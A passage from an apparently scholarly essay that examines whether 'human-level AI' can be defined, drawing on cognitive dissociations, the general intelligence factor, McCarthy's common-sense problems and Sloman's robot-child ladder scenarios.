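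Williams syndrome is present from birth, so it shows that abilities can develop unevenly, as well as become uneven after an injury. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* describes another developmental case, a 22-year-old woman known as H.C. Her hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, is about 30% smaller than normal, apparently because of how her brain formed before birth. She remembers events poorly, but her general knowledge is intact. Her profile would therefore need at least two rows for "lasting learning", instead of the single row in the invented profiles earlier.

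### Why test scores rise together

The strongest evidence for a single scale is that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at puzzles. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, now usually called *g*, contributes to performance on all such tests.

The invented scores below, out of 10, show what the finding means and what it leaves open.

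| Person | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Repeating digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Dev | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Eve | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Here the correlation is 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, 0.64 between vocabulary and digits, and 0.59 between puzzles and digits. To extract a general factor, a statistician would give each person a weighted total that captures as much as possible of what the three tests have in common. For these five people, an unweighted total would do almost as well.

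In seven of the ten possible pairs, one person does at least as well as the other on every test and better on at least one. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect that in only about a quarter of pairs. This is a serious point in favour of "levels". The toddler, the adult, the amnesiac and the machine were impossible to rank partly because their profiles were so unusual. Ordinary adults are easier to rank, although Dev and Eve show that two people can have the same total but different strengths.

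The general factor is also compatible with the dissociations. It describes how scores usually vary across a population, while a dissociation shows that a particular person can have one ability impaired and another intact. H.M.'s brain damage was very unusual, and it would take millions of people like him to remove the correlation between memory and other abilities.

The correlation is a poor guide to machines' abilities, though. In the table, each extra point for digits goes with 0.9 of a point for vocabulary, so someone who scored 10 for digits should score about 9.5 for vocabulary. A program that only stores digits would score 10 for digits and 0 for vocabulary. The prediction fails because the correlation depends on what makes people differ, such as health, schooling and genes, which affect many human abilities at once but don't act on the program. Similarly, people with long arms tend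 to have long legs because growth lengthens both, but a machine with a long arm need not have legs.

Stroke patients show how a correlation can mislead. If Kean and colleagues are right, language and reasoning decline together in many patients because the brain areas they depend on are near each other. A computer doesn't have this anatomy, so the correlation wouldn't help us predict what it can do.

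Machines may still have a general factor. Larger language models trained on more text often improve on many tests at once. But researchers would have to test machines to find out, and the pattern could differ from the human one. For example, a robot could learn more words without getting better at holding a cup.

### Jensen's hypothesis

McCarthy reported a working hypothesis from Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who spent much of his career studying the general factor of intelligence. Jensen suggested that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms, and that differences in their intelligence come from "quantitative biochemical and physiological conditions". McCarthy took these to be speed, short-term memory, and the ability to form accurate long-term memories and retrieve them.

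If Jensen was right, "human-level" could mean having the mechanisms that normal humans share. Nobody would have to choose between the cook and the mathematician as the standard, because both would have the same mechanisms in different strengths. A human-level machine would need those mechanisms, and its makers could choose its speed and memory separately.

The dissociations don't refute Jensen's hypothesis, because it covers only "normal" humans, which excludes the people whose abilities make the target hard to define. But they suggest that there are several mechanisms, since people can lose some and keep others. A machine could likewise have some and lack others, so its makers would need a list of mechanisms, and "level" would describe that list no better than it describes abilities.

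Chase and Simon's experiment fits the hypothesis in one respect, because the master and the beginner seemed to have the same limited short-term memory. The master also had a store of chess patterns. A machine with every human mechanism but no experience of chess would play like a beginner, so the target would also have to specify what the machine has learned.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of human abilities. McCarthy noted in 2007 that cognitive scientists had not yet determined exactly what they are. He also thought it very likely that AI mechanisms could usefully be organised differently from people's. If so, a machine that did everything people do by other means would fail to meet a target that required human mechanisms. Such a target would describe human-like AI, which most people who want human-level AI don't need.

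McCarthy added that, whether or not Jensen was right about people, computers were in the reverse position. They had plenty of speed and memory, where Jensen thought people differ, but lacked many of the mechanisms that people share. Their abilities depended on which mechanisms programmers understood well enough to program. McCarthy also denied that computer programs have IQs, because IQ is based on how fast intelligence develops in children. He expected a program's IQ test score to be only weakly related to its usefulness, since tasks such as repeating digits are trivial for a computer.

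McCarthy's account of where programs get their abilities is out of date. Engineers now train language models on large amounts of text, and a trained model can have abilities that nobody knows how to program. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gives results for a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an "if… then" rule. In English, people gave the right answer 19% of the time, ChatGPT 85%, Claude 98% and Gemini 100%. These models have either the mechanism the puzzle requires or a good substitute for it.

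McCarthy's comparison still holds in another way, because machines' abilities remain uneven where we wouldn't expect a person's to be. In Russian, ChatGPT's score on the same puzzle fell to 45%, while Claude and Gemini both scored 100%. A person fluent in two languages who understands a puzzle in one would normally understand it in the other. Russian-speaking people scored 49%, so ChatGPT went from far ahead of people in English to slightly behind them in Russian. The Russian speakers also did much better than the English speakers, so the two versions of the puzzle or the two groups may have differed in other ways.

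### Does a "level" rank people?

Some people object to "human-level" on moral grounds, because if the phrase names a threshold that a machine can fail to reach, some humans will fail to reach it too. A standard that required ordinary conversation would put S.A. and G.S. below "human level", and one that required remembering yesterday would exclude H.M. Dietrich and colleagues remark that human intelligence is often "just defined by pointing", as whatever "(most) humans have". The people excluded by "most" often have disabilities.

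The history of intelligence testing shows that this worry is not only about words. Fletcher and Khan point out that IQ tests are only a little over a century old, that critics accused the early ones of favouring certain kinds of knowledge, and that people have used the results for political ends. In 1927, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck against her will. Officials had classed her as "feeble-minded", partly on the evidence of a test that gave her a mental age of nine. In 1969, Jensen caused an uproar by suggesting that genes might partly explain why Black Americans had lower average IQs than white Americans. His hypothesis about shared mechanisms doesn't depend on that suggestion.

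Fletcher and Khan conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". They are right that choosing a threshold involves a judgement about which abilities matter. But it doesn't follow that describing abilities is wrong or requires ranking people's worth. G.S. can't follow a complex sentence but can work out a rule, and neither fact determines how much he matters.

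When defending people with disabilities, it is safer to deny that a person's worth depends on scores at all than to use the common defense that they are clever. MIT's *Separating logic and language*, an article about the aphasia study, includes the remark that difficulties with language "are not indicative of how smart or capable someone is". The remark is true and useful, because strangers may well think a person with aphasia is confused. But pointing out that people are clever doesn't help someone with advanced dementia who has lost most abilities.

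A list of competences is easier to reconcile with that view than a single level is, because its entries don't have to be combined into one score. It is also more useful to the person it describes. Someone looking after H.M. needed to know that he would forget a warning about a hot stove but could still learn a skill by practising it, and they could not have worked out either fact from his IQ of 112.

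## McCarthy's narrowing to the problems a useful robot would face

If a target for AI should list competences instead of naming a level, someone has to choose the competences. McCarthy chose his by considering problems rather than people. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk published in a journal in 2007, he asked what an agent needs to achieve goals in the world, then concentrated on goals that people might want a robot to achieve for them. Defining the target as a set of problems avoids having to decide whether a cook or a mathematician should be the human standard.

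McCarthy was partly complaining that many of his colleagues, faced with slow progress and a demand for products, had redefined AI in ways that left part of the work to people. MYCIN, for instance, was useful only because the doctors who consulted it knew the things about patients that the program couldn't represent.

### From people to problems

McCarthy saw two routes to human-level AI. Researchers could learn enough about the human intellect to simulate it, or they could study the problems involved in achieving goals and write programs to solve them. He expected both to succeed eventually and saw them as "more a race" than a choice, but he took the second himself. He argued that people can't observe their own thinking well enough to copy it. The brain scans of the time showed which areas used more glucose during mental arithmetic, but not what those areas were doing.

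"Achieving goals in the world" is very broad, since ants do it too. McCarthy therefore narrowed the goal to the problems of a "human scale robot", and then to those that people "might be inclined to relegate to sufficiently intelligent robots". A robot of that size deals with cups, doors and dogs rather than molecules or planets. Its senses give it far too little information to predict all the effects of its actions. It also has to interact with people and keep track of what it knows and what it could find out. McCarthy (2004) predicted in another talk that we or our descendants would have "smart robot servants".

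Suppose someone sends such a robot to collect a prescription, and it finds the pharmacy closed. It might look for another pharmacy, or phone its owner to ask whether the medicine can wait until morning. We can judge how well it handled the errand without deciding whether it matches a toddler, a pharmacist, or H.M., who would probably have forgotten the errand on the way.

This approach also explains why a robot needn't copy human peculiarities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971), McCarthy argued that the right method for solving a problem sometimes depends only on the problem. His example was alpha-beta pruning, a way to examine fewer moves in games such as chess, which grew out of an observation he made in 1956. Suppose a player has found a move that wins a pawn, then considers a second move and sees a reply that would leave it winning nothing. The player can ignore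 the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. McCarthy thought that every human player reasons like this, including the programmers who forgot to put it in their programs. He said that good play requires this reasoning or something equivalent, "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian".

Researchers can discover which abilities a robot needs by studying the problems it would face, and the robot can do without the rest. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), McCarthy suggested that robots probably don't need weakness of will. In 2007 he added that the human mind has many peculiarities and that he wasn't sure anyone was serious about imitating all of them. A robot servant does need to know about some of these peculiarities. To remind its owner to take a pill, it must know that people forget things, but it needn't be forgetful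 itself.

### The barometer problem

McCarthy used the term "informatic situation" for the kinds of information and the methods of reasoning available to an agent. In a bounded informatic situation, a person has already decided which facts are relevant. For example, an astronomer who predicts a comet's path from Newton's law of gravity leaves out the gas escaping from the comet and the force of the solar wind. If these turn out to matter, somebody has to write a new theory.

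Adding probabilities doesn't remove the boundary. A program that predicts the roll of a die might give each face a probability of one in six, but it wouldn't cover the case where the die rolls under the sofa.

In the common sense informatic situation, the known facts are incomplete and nobody has fixed in advance which facts might be relevant. McCarthy illustrated this with an exam question, discussed by physicists in the *American Journal of Physics*, that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended answer is to measure the air pressure at the bottom and the top. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air, so if the mercury column is 4.5 millimetres shorter at the top, the building is about 50 metres high (0.0045 × 11,000 ≈ 50).

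But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or lower it on a string and measure the string. A student with a ruler could compare the barometer's shadow with the building's, and one with a rope could climb down the wall using the barometer as a measuring rod. McCarthy also mentions offering the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the answer, or ignoring the barometer and multiplying the number of storeys by ten feet.

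Suppose a program has to grade these answers. For the falling barometer, it needs Galileo's law, s = ½gt², where s is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 3.2 seconds gives a height of about 50 metres. The program also needs the information that buildings have roofs and that people are slow to press the button on a stopwatch, since a timing error of a fifth of a second changes the answer by about six metres. For the janitor answer, it needs the information that janitors know about buildings and might like to own a barometer.

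A programmer could put all six alternatives into the program, but a student could then think of a seventh. Sloman and colleagues suggest jumping off the building with a stopwatch, which is valid physics but could kill the student.

McCarthy did not object to people putting themselves in a bounded situation, as they often do. A sensible student infers that a physics exam question is about air pressure and ignores the janitor. This is reasonable because the student chose the boundary and can abandon it. Similarly, the robot on its way to the pharmacy can plan its route using only a map until it finds the road flooded.

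MYCIN couldn't take account of anything outside its boundary. McCarthy pointed out that nobody could tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died, because it had no way to represent a previous patient. Programmers could redesign such a system when its boundary proved too narrow, but "there is no-one to redesign a human from the outside". Humans have to take account of new phenomena themselves, and McCarthy thought a human-level system must do the same. This is the most usable part of his answer because an observer can check it without choosing a reference person, by introducing a change the designers didn't foresee and seeing whether an engineer has to step in.

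### Seven problems

At the end of the 1996 talk, McCarthy listed seven problems that researchers would have to solve before a program could succeed in the common sense informatic situation. Most of the examples below come from his papers.

1. Common sense knowledge of the world, especially of what actions and events cause. Someone who wants to time a falling barometer has to know that it will drop if they let go of it, and that it will probably break.
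2. Languages that can express what a person or robot can actually find out. Many early AI programs worked in the "blocks world", a simplified tabletop where one block was either on another or not. If a robot's camera showed a block resting half on another, the program had no way to record it.
3. Elaboration tolerance, the ability to add a fact without starting again. In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If we add that one missionary can walk on water, a person simply adjusts the solution. McCarthy worked through about 25 such changes to the puzzle.
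4. Nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that new facts may overturn. People who hear about a bird assume that it can fly, and they change their minds when they learn that it is a penguin. In ordinary logic, an extra fact never removes a conclusion.
5. Contexts. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective and his mother's maiden name is undefined. In American legal history, Holmes is a judge and his mother's maiden name was Jackson.
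6. Introspection, the ability to observe one's own mental states. By the age of five, a typical child who has found crayons in a box can remember having thought that it contained candy.
7. Action. Wearing clothes is a precondition of air travel, but no travel agent mentions it. A program that plans a trip has to assume that countless unstated preconditions will hold unless there is evidence against them. It also has to work out the side effects of each action and what the action leaves unchanged. McCarthy thought that one solution should cover all of these difficulties.

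Even a very good reasoner will make some mistakes in such situations. McCarthy cites Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the Earth in the nineteenth century from its rate of cooling. Kelvin's first answer was 98 million years and his later ones were 20 to 40 million, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. McCarthy explains that Kelvin assumed the known sources of heat were the only ones, because nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay. Geophysicists now blame Kelvin's assumption that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction more than his ignorance of radioactive decay, but that is a mistake of the same kind. Kelvin would fail a target that required correct conclusions every time. A sensible target would allow for reasonable errors, much as Turing asked people to do when he appealed for fair play.

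The list is flawed as a specification because it mixes competences with methods. Changing one's mind about a penguin is a competence that a tester can check. But the fifth item, which McCarthy calls in full "contexts as objects", is a proposal about how to build a program. He doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each item. He also meant the requirements to apply to any method. The abstract of his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* describes the tasks as "independent of the AI methodology chosen", and in 2004 he said that his requirements applied equally to programs that use logic and to neural networks.

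If so, only the competences should count. Current language models easily answer questions about penguins, the two Holmeses and the missionary who walks on water, although nobody gave them a logic of contexts. If a doctor tells a model that the last patient with these symptoms died, it will take this into account.

The barometer question is no longer a good test because it is famous, and the models have almost certainly seen the answers in training. A better test would use an unfamiliar object, an unfamiliar goal, and preferably a real building.

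### Where people come back in

Earlier, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy had compared machines with people instead of starting from problems. He wrote that programs still couldn't do some verbal reasoning so simple that "any non-feeble minded human" can do it. Officials had applied the term "feeble-minded" to Carrie Buck. This benchmark sets a threshold, but only by leaving out everyone below it. It is also nearly circular, since a person who couldn't do such simple reasoning might be classed as feeble-minded for that reason.

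The word "verbal" unintentionally excludes others. S.A. and G.S., the two people with aphasia, would probably fail a test of verbal reasoning, even though they could still work out rules.

The reasoning McCarthy had in mind was simple. In his example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. A proposed program called the Advice Taker would start from 17 premises, including that the man's car is at home and that he can drive anywhere in the county, and deduce that he should walk to the car.

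The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the man shouldn't take a taxi or cancel his flight, and how a machine storing millions of facts would find the few it needed. He added that finding the relevant premises is something "many humans are not always able to carry out successfully", and saw no reason to expect machines to do what people find difficult.

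McCarthy and Bar-Hillel were describing different standards. Nearly everybody can find their way to an airport and has at some time arrived without something they needed. "Humans can do this" is true only if it means that they usually succeed, not that they always do. McCarthy replied to several of Bar-Hillel's criticisms in print but didn't address this one.

In his reply, McCarthy said he had not given the program a separate sentence for each possible journey, such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A county with n places would need n(n − 1) such sentences, or 9,900 for a hundred places. People clearly don't have all of these in their memories, so he thought it "would be cheating" to let the machine start with them. A target therefore has to state what a machine may know before the test begins, as well as what it must do.

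McCarthy's later work again refers to people. In 2006 he described the common sense informatic situation as that of a human with "ordinary" abilities to observe and reason and "ordinary innate knowledge". The word "ordinary" seems to bring back the typical healthy adult, but he could have left it out. In 1996 he had written simply of "a thinking human". H.M. was a thinking human, and like anyone else he faced incomplete facts and uncertain consequences whenever he tried to cook a meal.

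The comparison with humans is harder to remove from the 2004 talk, in which McCarthy required an agent to reason about its own mental state at least as well as a human. He could describe the kind of problem without mentioning people, but he needed the comparison to specify how well the agent should do.

### A robot child

McCarthy used children differently in *The Well-Designed Child*, which he circulated in 1997 and published in 2008. He wanted designers to build some basic knowledge of the world into robots, as evolution has done with babies. Since the 1950s, people had proposed building a machine with a blank mind, like John Locke's baby, and letting it learn from experience. McCarthy thought that such a machine would take a very long time to work out that the world contains three-dimensional objects.

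In slides from 2007 with the same title, he listed what a robot child should be able to do. It should expect objects to persist when they are out of sight and to move continuously. It should recognise the parts of an object, and be ready to learn about natural kinds, such as lemons, which always have more properties to discover. It should plan backwards from a goal (to do A, I must first do B, and before that C). He wrote that it would mostly have the innate abilities that researchers attribute to real children, "but sometimes we can do better".

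Real children are therefore a source of ideas rather than the standard. Designers should consider building in anything useful that babies know, but use a better design if one exists. The slides give no worked example of an improvement, but one could involve curiosity. Simon Sparks (2001), in *McCarthy: The Well Designed Child*, a student's commentary on the paper, quotes a passage about the saw marks on the boards of McCarthy's office wall. The marks offer as much "information", in the technical sense, as finding out what is available for lunch. A baby's or robot's curiosity therefore has to focus on what might be relevant to it. A baby has good reason to investigate anything that might be food, but a household robot would do better to learn where its owner leaves the keys.

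Sparks objects that McCarthy left out desire, without which, according to the paper, a child would not explore at all. The omission is serious if the aim is a robot that could pass for a person. A robot servant may only need to want what its owner has asked for.

The slides also contain one of McCarthy's most exact targets, taken from an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. The experimenters showed some of the babies an object going behind a screen and, shortly afterwards, a second object coming out the other side, as though the first had knocked it. They repeated this until the babies were bored, then took the screen away and showed two versions. In one, the first object hit the second and set it moving. In the other, the first object stopped short, but the second moved off anyway. The babies who had seen the screened event looked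 longer at the second version, while babies who hadn't looked at both for the same time. McCarthy concluded that the first group had inferred a collision behind the screen.

He challenged researchers to build a robot baby that could do this "honestly". It could start out with knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects, but not with any knowledge that combined the two. The challenge specifies a competence, an age group and the knowledge the robot may begin with. It also implies that the robot succeeds if it is more surprised by the second version. Making the target this precise limits it to one small ability.

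### Everest and the chicken

McCarthy might have replied that nobody needs an exact definition of human-level AI. He wrote that when a concept is inherently approximate, "it is a waste of time to try to give it a precise definition". For many rocks, there is no fact about whether they belong to Mount Everest. Yet it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Everest in 1953, and that McCarthy never set foot on it. There is also a definite answer to whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the top in 1924, although nobody knows it.

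His other example was the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it, and wringing its neck harms it. But is it better off living in luxury until someone slaughters it, or escaping and taking its chances with starvation and foxes? McCarthy thought that no amount of research on chickens would answer this. In the 2004 talk, McCarthy wrote the clear part as a formula:

Welfare(x, Result(Kill(x), s)) < Welfare(x, s)

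Here x is a chicken, s is a situation, and Result(Kill(x), s) is the situation that follows if someone kills x. The formula means that killing the chicken lowers its welfare. We can accept this even though Welfare(x, s) often has no definite value.

The argument extends easily to the phrase "human-level AI", though he didn't apply it there himself. We can be sure that MYCIN was not human-level AI without first deciding whether toddlers and people with amnesia have human-level intelligence.

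Everest has uncertain edges, but climbers still know they have finished when they reach the summit. A chicken's welfare has no such endpoint to serve as a goal, and when each of two lives is better in some way, there may be no answer about which is better overall.

"Human-level" is more like the chicken's welfare, since some ability profiles can't be ranked against each other either. McCarthy's defence therefore works for claims that a system is obviously far from the goal, or that this year's version is better than last year's, but it doesn't help a team tell whether it has reached the goal.

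### Master-level go

In a 2005 manifesto on the future of AI, McCarthy called human-level AI "not directly definable". He instead gave examples of human abilities that the best programs still lacked, including playing go at master level and learning science from the internet.

In 1971 McCarthy reported that the best go program couldn't beat a novice, and in 2007 he was still calling the programs' poor play a "scandalous weakness". He thought they lacked the human player's ability to divide a position into parts, analyse each part separately and then consider how the parts affect one another. Programmers didn't know how to make a computer do this well.

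In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. Nobody programmed it to divide positions into parts, though its networks may have learned to do something equivalent.

Programs have largely acquired the other ability too. Engineers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and the best now answer difficult science questions more accurately than specialists in the subject. They can also look up a paper they haven't seen and reason about its contents, which is probably closer to what McCarthy meant.

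Few people concluded in 2016 that human-level AI had arrived. A system that lacks a required ability hasn't reached the goal, but gaining that ability shows success only if nothing else is missing. McCarthy gave examples rather than a complete list, so researchers could work through all of them and still not know whether they had finished.

Master-level go is also an odd requirement, because nearly all humans lack it. By including it, McCarthy came close to using the "everyone" reading, which sets the standard by the best person at each competence.

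### Whose tasks count

The 1996 target still requires a typical customer, even though it doesn't require a typical human. People differ in what they would hand over to a robot, just as they differ in what they can do. A blind person might want a robot to read the post aloud, and a farmer might want one to help a cow give birth. Parents would disagree about whether to let a robot bathe their toddler.

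McCarthy wrote of the tasks people would hand over to "sufficiently intelligent" robots. This makes the list of tasks even harder to settle, because people will presumably trust more capable robots with more tasks, so the goal would change as the robots improve.

McCarthy imagined an extreme case in a short story, *The Robot and the Baby*. A single mother with an addiction has a household robot. The robot warns her that her baby won't eat and may die without human love, and she tells the robot to love the baby. The law in the story requires household robots to follow a "not-a-person principle". If the target for AI includes whatever people are inclined to hand over to a robot, it includes loving this baby. If the mother's inclination doesn't count, someone has to decide whose inclinations do. One way to decide is to count only work that people pay for, as some later definitions of AGI do.

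McCarthy also didn't say how well the robot must perform. In 1959 he said that a program has common sense if it deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it knows. By 2006 he had changed "immediate" to "reasonable" and added a requirement for "sufficient" knowledge of the world, but he still didn't say how much would be sufficient.

The barometer problem shows why this is difficult. Nobody can require a robot to find 90% of the correct answers, because there is no complete list of them. A tester could compare the robot's answers with those of a group of people, but would then have to choose the group.

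A threshold is easier to set for a particular errand. A buyer might require that the robot bring back the right medicine 99 times out of 100 and never bring back the wrong one. Requirements like these are precise, and the buyer can set them without measuring a human first. But they also make the phrase "human-level" unnecessary, because they specify a useful robot regardless of whether it matches a human.

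### What babies and crows can do

Sloman and colleagues accepted McCarthy's distinction between the two informatic situations but thought his list was far too short. They called his seven problems "primarily intellectual" because these concern thinking, answering questions, giving reasons and solving problems. But even before they can talk, children play with water, mud and food, and find out what they can squash, pour or tear.

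Other animals build nests, pick berries and catch fleeing prey without any language like ours. Betty, a New Caledonian crow in an Oxford laboratory, made hooks out of wire.

Sloman and colleagues illustrated what is missing with a poor-quality photograph of a cup and saucer. Most people who look at it can see where a finger and thumb could grip the cup, and how the hand would have to turn as it moved around the rim. They can also imagine what would happen if someone put a pencil through the handle and lifted. Sloman and colleagues asked widely but could find no computer vision system that understood surfaces well enough to do this. They suggested that seeing and handling three-dimensional objects requires far more computation than researchers had recognised, and that human language may depend on older abilities of this kind.

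The objection is correct by McCarthy's own standard. Many of the jobs people would like to give a robot servant are physical, such as washing cups, folding clothes and lifting someone out of bed. The seven problems therefore cover only part of the target he set a few pages earlier.

The animal examples are less useful as a source of requirements. Sloman and colleagues say that humans can't hunt in the dark or leap through treetops, but few people want a servant that can do either. The examples are better evidence that an agent can have impressive abilities without human language.

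McCarthy did consider the physical world. In 1971 he noted that nobody knew how to program a machine to find the people in a scene and say where their limbs were, or how to describe a plant or a head of hair. In *Robots* (1972), he wrote about the scientific effort to build a machine that perceives objects and events "in the physical world like a human". His requirements in the 2004 talk include knowing about dogs as flexible objects with a feel and a smell, and being able to find one's keys in a pocket and take them out. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that McCarthy's paper on the well-designed child raises further points.

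These papers answer the part of the objection that concerns perception. The robot child has to work out a solid object's shape from flat images and connect what it sees with what it feels. But McCarthy wrote mostly about what the child should know and said very little about skilled movement. A robot may know that unsupported objects fall and still not know how hard to grip a wet cup. Nor did he explain how fingers find keys in a pocket. McCarthy described his plan for the child as "not even a sketch of a design".

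Sloman liked the idea enough to borrow the phrase "well-designed child" for his own project, in which he tried to specify what such a child should be able to do. When McCarthy's paper appeared in a journal in 2008, Sloman published a companion, *The well-designed young mathematician*, which treats McCarthy's child as one of many possible designs, each suited to different requirements.

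## Sloman's use of scenarios to specify a child-like robot

In November 2002 Tony Tether, the director of DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked researchers planning a programme on "cognitive systems" for metrics of progress. Sloman responded with *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, notes he first drafted that December, according to *Documents about Proposal GC-5 'Architecture of Brain and Mind'*. Sloman thought such a complex project needed precise descriptions before numerical metrics, and he suggested writing these descriptions as short scripts about a robot child. In one script, the child builds a ladder, finds that the rungs are loose and refuses to climb it.

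### Why a child of two to five

Sloman argued that people who want to build a complete, human-like mind should first aim for many of the abilities of a child between two and five, an age range he called "illustrative rather than definitive". He did not claim that anyone could build a convincing copy of a child within a few decades, or that anyone should.

An expert adult is a poor first target for AI because adults have already adapted to one culture, while the design of a four-year-old's mind must be general enough to suit almost any culture.

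The drawback with newborns is that they reveal very little about what is going on in their heads. In *Grand Challenge 5*, a proposal for a British research project of 15 to 20 years, Sloman reported the view that this makes them unsuitable as a target, whereas a huge amount is known about what older children can and can't do. Researchers who worked out what kind of design produces a typical five-year-old could then reason backwards to newborns, because whatever is going on in a newborn must be able to grow into that design. Like McCarthy, Sloman also doubted that newborns start with only a general ability to learn.

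*The "right" problem for AI... a personal view*, a web page last updated in about 2013, takes the opposite view. It argues that later abilities build on what children learn in infancy, so researchers who skip infancy will probably build the later stages wrongly. The page also calls language understanding a "wrong" problem, arguing that machines would not reach human-level competence in language until researchers had worked out how infants begin to acquire common sense. That prediction has failed, because engineers trained language models on text, without anything like an infancy, and the models now converse far better than any five-year-old. Their success also weakens Sloman's case, since he thought that modelling a young child might be a crucial step towards anything like an adult.

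Sloman didn't insist on his choice. In *Grand Challenge 5*, he wrote that researchers could pursue both strategies in parallel.

### From competences to scripts

Sloman said researchers should first divide the child's abilities into "sub-domains of competence", such as handling objects or answering questions, and write scenarios for each, rather than rely on brainstorming alone. They should then write scenarios that need several abilities at once, because one ability may help another, interrupt it or compete with it. For example, a child carrying a full cup when someone calls has to decide whether to put the cup down before turning round.

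A scenario, which Sloman called a "mini-film-script", describes an episode in which the child or robot displays a competence. Few scenarios can test just one competence. For instance, a robot can't show that it communicates unless it also perceives or does something worth communicating about.

Many scenarios need a matching meta-scenario, in which the robot shows some understanding of what it did. It might explain a decision, say what would have happened if it had acted differently, or say why it didn't do something. As far as Sloman knew, no robot at the time could do any of these things.

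Negative scenarios describe what the robot is not expected to do. People who watch a robot fetch a box from a shelf may assume that it could also fetch a cat. A negative scenario would rule this out by limiting the robot to things that keep still. The reasons for an exclusion may be technical, ethical or commercial. The term "human-level" has no such exclusions, so people can assume almost anything about a machine described that way.

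The scripts describe only behaviour, and Sloman admitted that this makes them shallow, since infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. This is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to know how minds work, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a machine that can do what people do.

### The ladder

Sloman's main example has 13 steps. He left readers to work out which abilities each step involves, so the right-hand column of the table below is only one possible answer. The table leaves out his fifth step, in which the child explains why it is moving the ladder.

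| Step | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ladder is in place. The child climbs it, takes a box from a high shelf and climbs down. | Climbing and grasping in pursuit of a goal |
| 2 | The box is too far to one side, so the child climbs down, moves the ladder and tries again. | Noticing a failure and correcting its cause |
| 3 | The ladder is lying across the room. The child drags it over and leans it against the wall. | Preparing the conditions for a plan |
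| 4 | Someone asks the child why it is climbing, and it answers, "To get the box." | Knowing its own goal and what the questioner wants to know |
| 6 | The child says that climbing would be unsafe if the foot of the ladder were right against the wall, and explains why. | Judging an action without trying it |
| 7 | It says what would happen if the foot were further out. | Predicting the effect of a change in position |
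| 8 | Another child can't reach the shelf. The robot suggests moving the foot of the ladder closer to the wall and offers to hold it. | Understanding someone else's problem and cooperating |
| 9 | There is no ladder, only rails, rungs and a mallet. The child builds one. | Making a tool |
| 10 | The rungs fit loosely. The child builds the ladder but refuses to climb it. | Abandoning a plan that has become dangerous |
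| 11 | It explains why the ladder is unsafe. | Connecting a loose rung with a fall |
| 12 | It suggests nails, glue or wedges. | Thinking of a repair |
| 13 | With practice, it becomes quicker and more fluent. | Improving a skill |

Sloman asks why "To get to the top of the ladder" would be a bad answer to the question in step 4, even though it is true. Presumably the questioner can already see that the child is going up and wants to know what for. If the other children had bet that the robot couldn't reach the top, the same answer would be good. Testers therefore can't mark the answers against a fixed list, just as McCarthy's program couldn't grade every use of a barometer against one.

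Steps 7 and 8 require some physics. If a 3-metre ladder stands with its foot 0.75 metres from the wall, its top reaches √(3² − 0.75²) ≈ 2.90 metres. With the foot 2 metres out, the top reaches only 2.24 metres, and a child could see the drop.

Explaining why the ladder is now less safe is much harder. If we ignore the ladder's weight and any friction at the wall, a climber at the top is safe from sliding only if

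μ ≥ d/h

where μ is the coefficient of friction between the ladder and the floor, d is the distance from the foot to the wall, and h is the height of the top. The ladder needs a coefficient of 0.26 in the first position and 0.89 in the second, which is more than many floors provide. Sloman didn't expect a child to know this, though a child might give a more intuitive answer, such as "It'll slide."

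In step 8, the foot moves towards the wall and the danger changes. The ladder is now less likely to slide and more likely to tip backwards with the climber on it. Sloman therefore wants the robot to say that holding the ladder stops it from rotating, rather than that it stops the foot from slipping. A robot that had memorised "hold the ladder so it doesn't slip" would do the right thing for the wrong reason. (The plan wouldn't help the other child much either. Moving the foot from 0.75 to 0.3 metres from the wall raises the top by about 8 centimetres.)

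The parts of the scenario with loose rungs distinguish abilities that people might expect to go together. One robot could refuse to climb because a sensor had detected a wobble, without being able to explain the danger, while another could explain it well and then climb anyway. Refusing shows good judgement only if the same robot climbs a sound ladder, since a robot that never climbs anything would also refuse. Sloman also suggests a variant in which the robot sees another child about to climb and warns them, which requires knowing that people can get hurt and don't like it.

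Sloman thought scenarios could also describe the effects of brain damage. A script based on H.M., for example, would have the robot get quicker at climbing the ladder from day to day without remembering that it had ever climbed one.

The ladder example omits most of what a child can do. Everything in it except the robot and the other child is rigid, and nobody bargains, gets hungry, plays with mud or tries to catch something. Sloman estimated that a full project would need several hundred scenarios, or even thousands.

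### Order without a score

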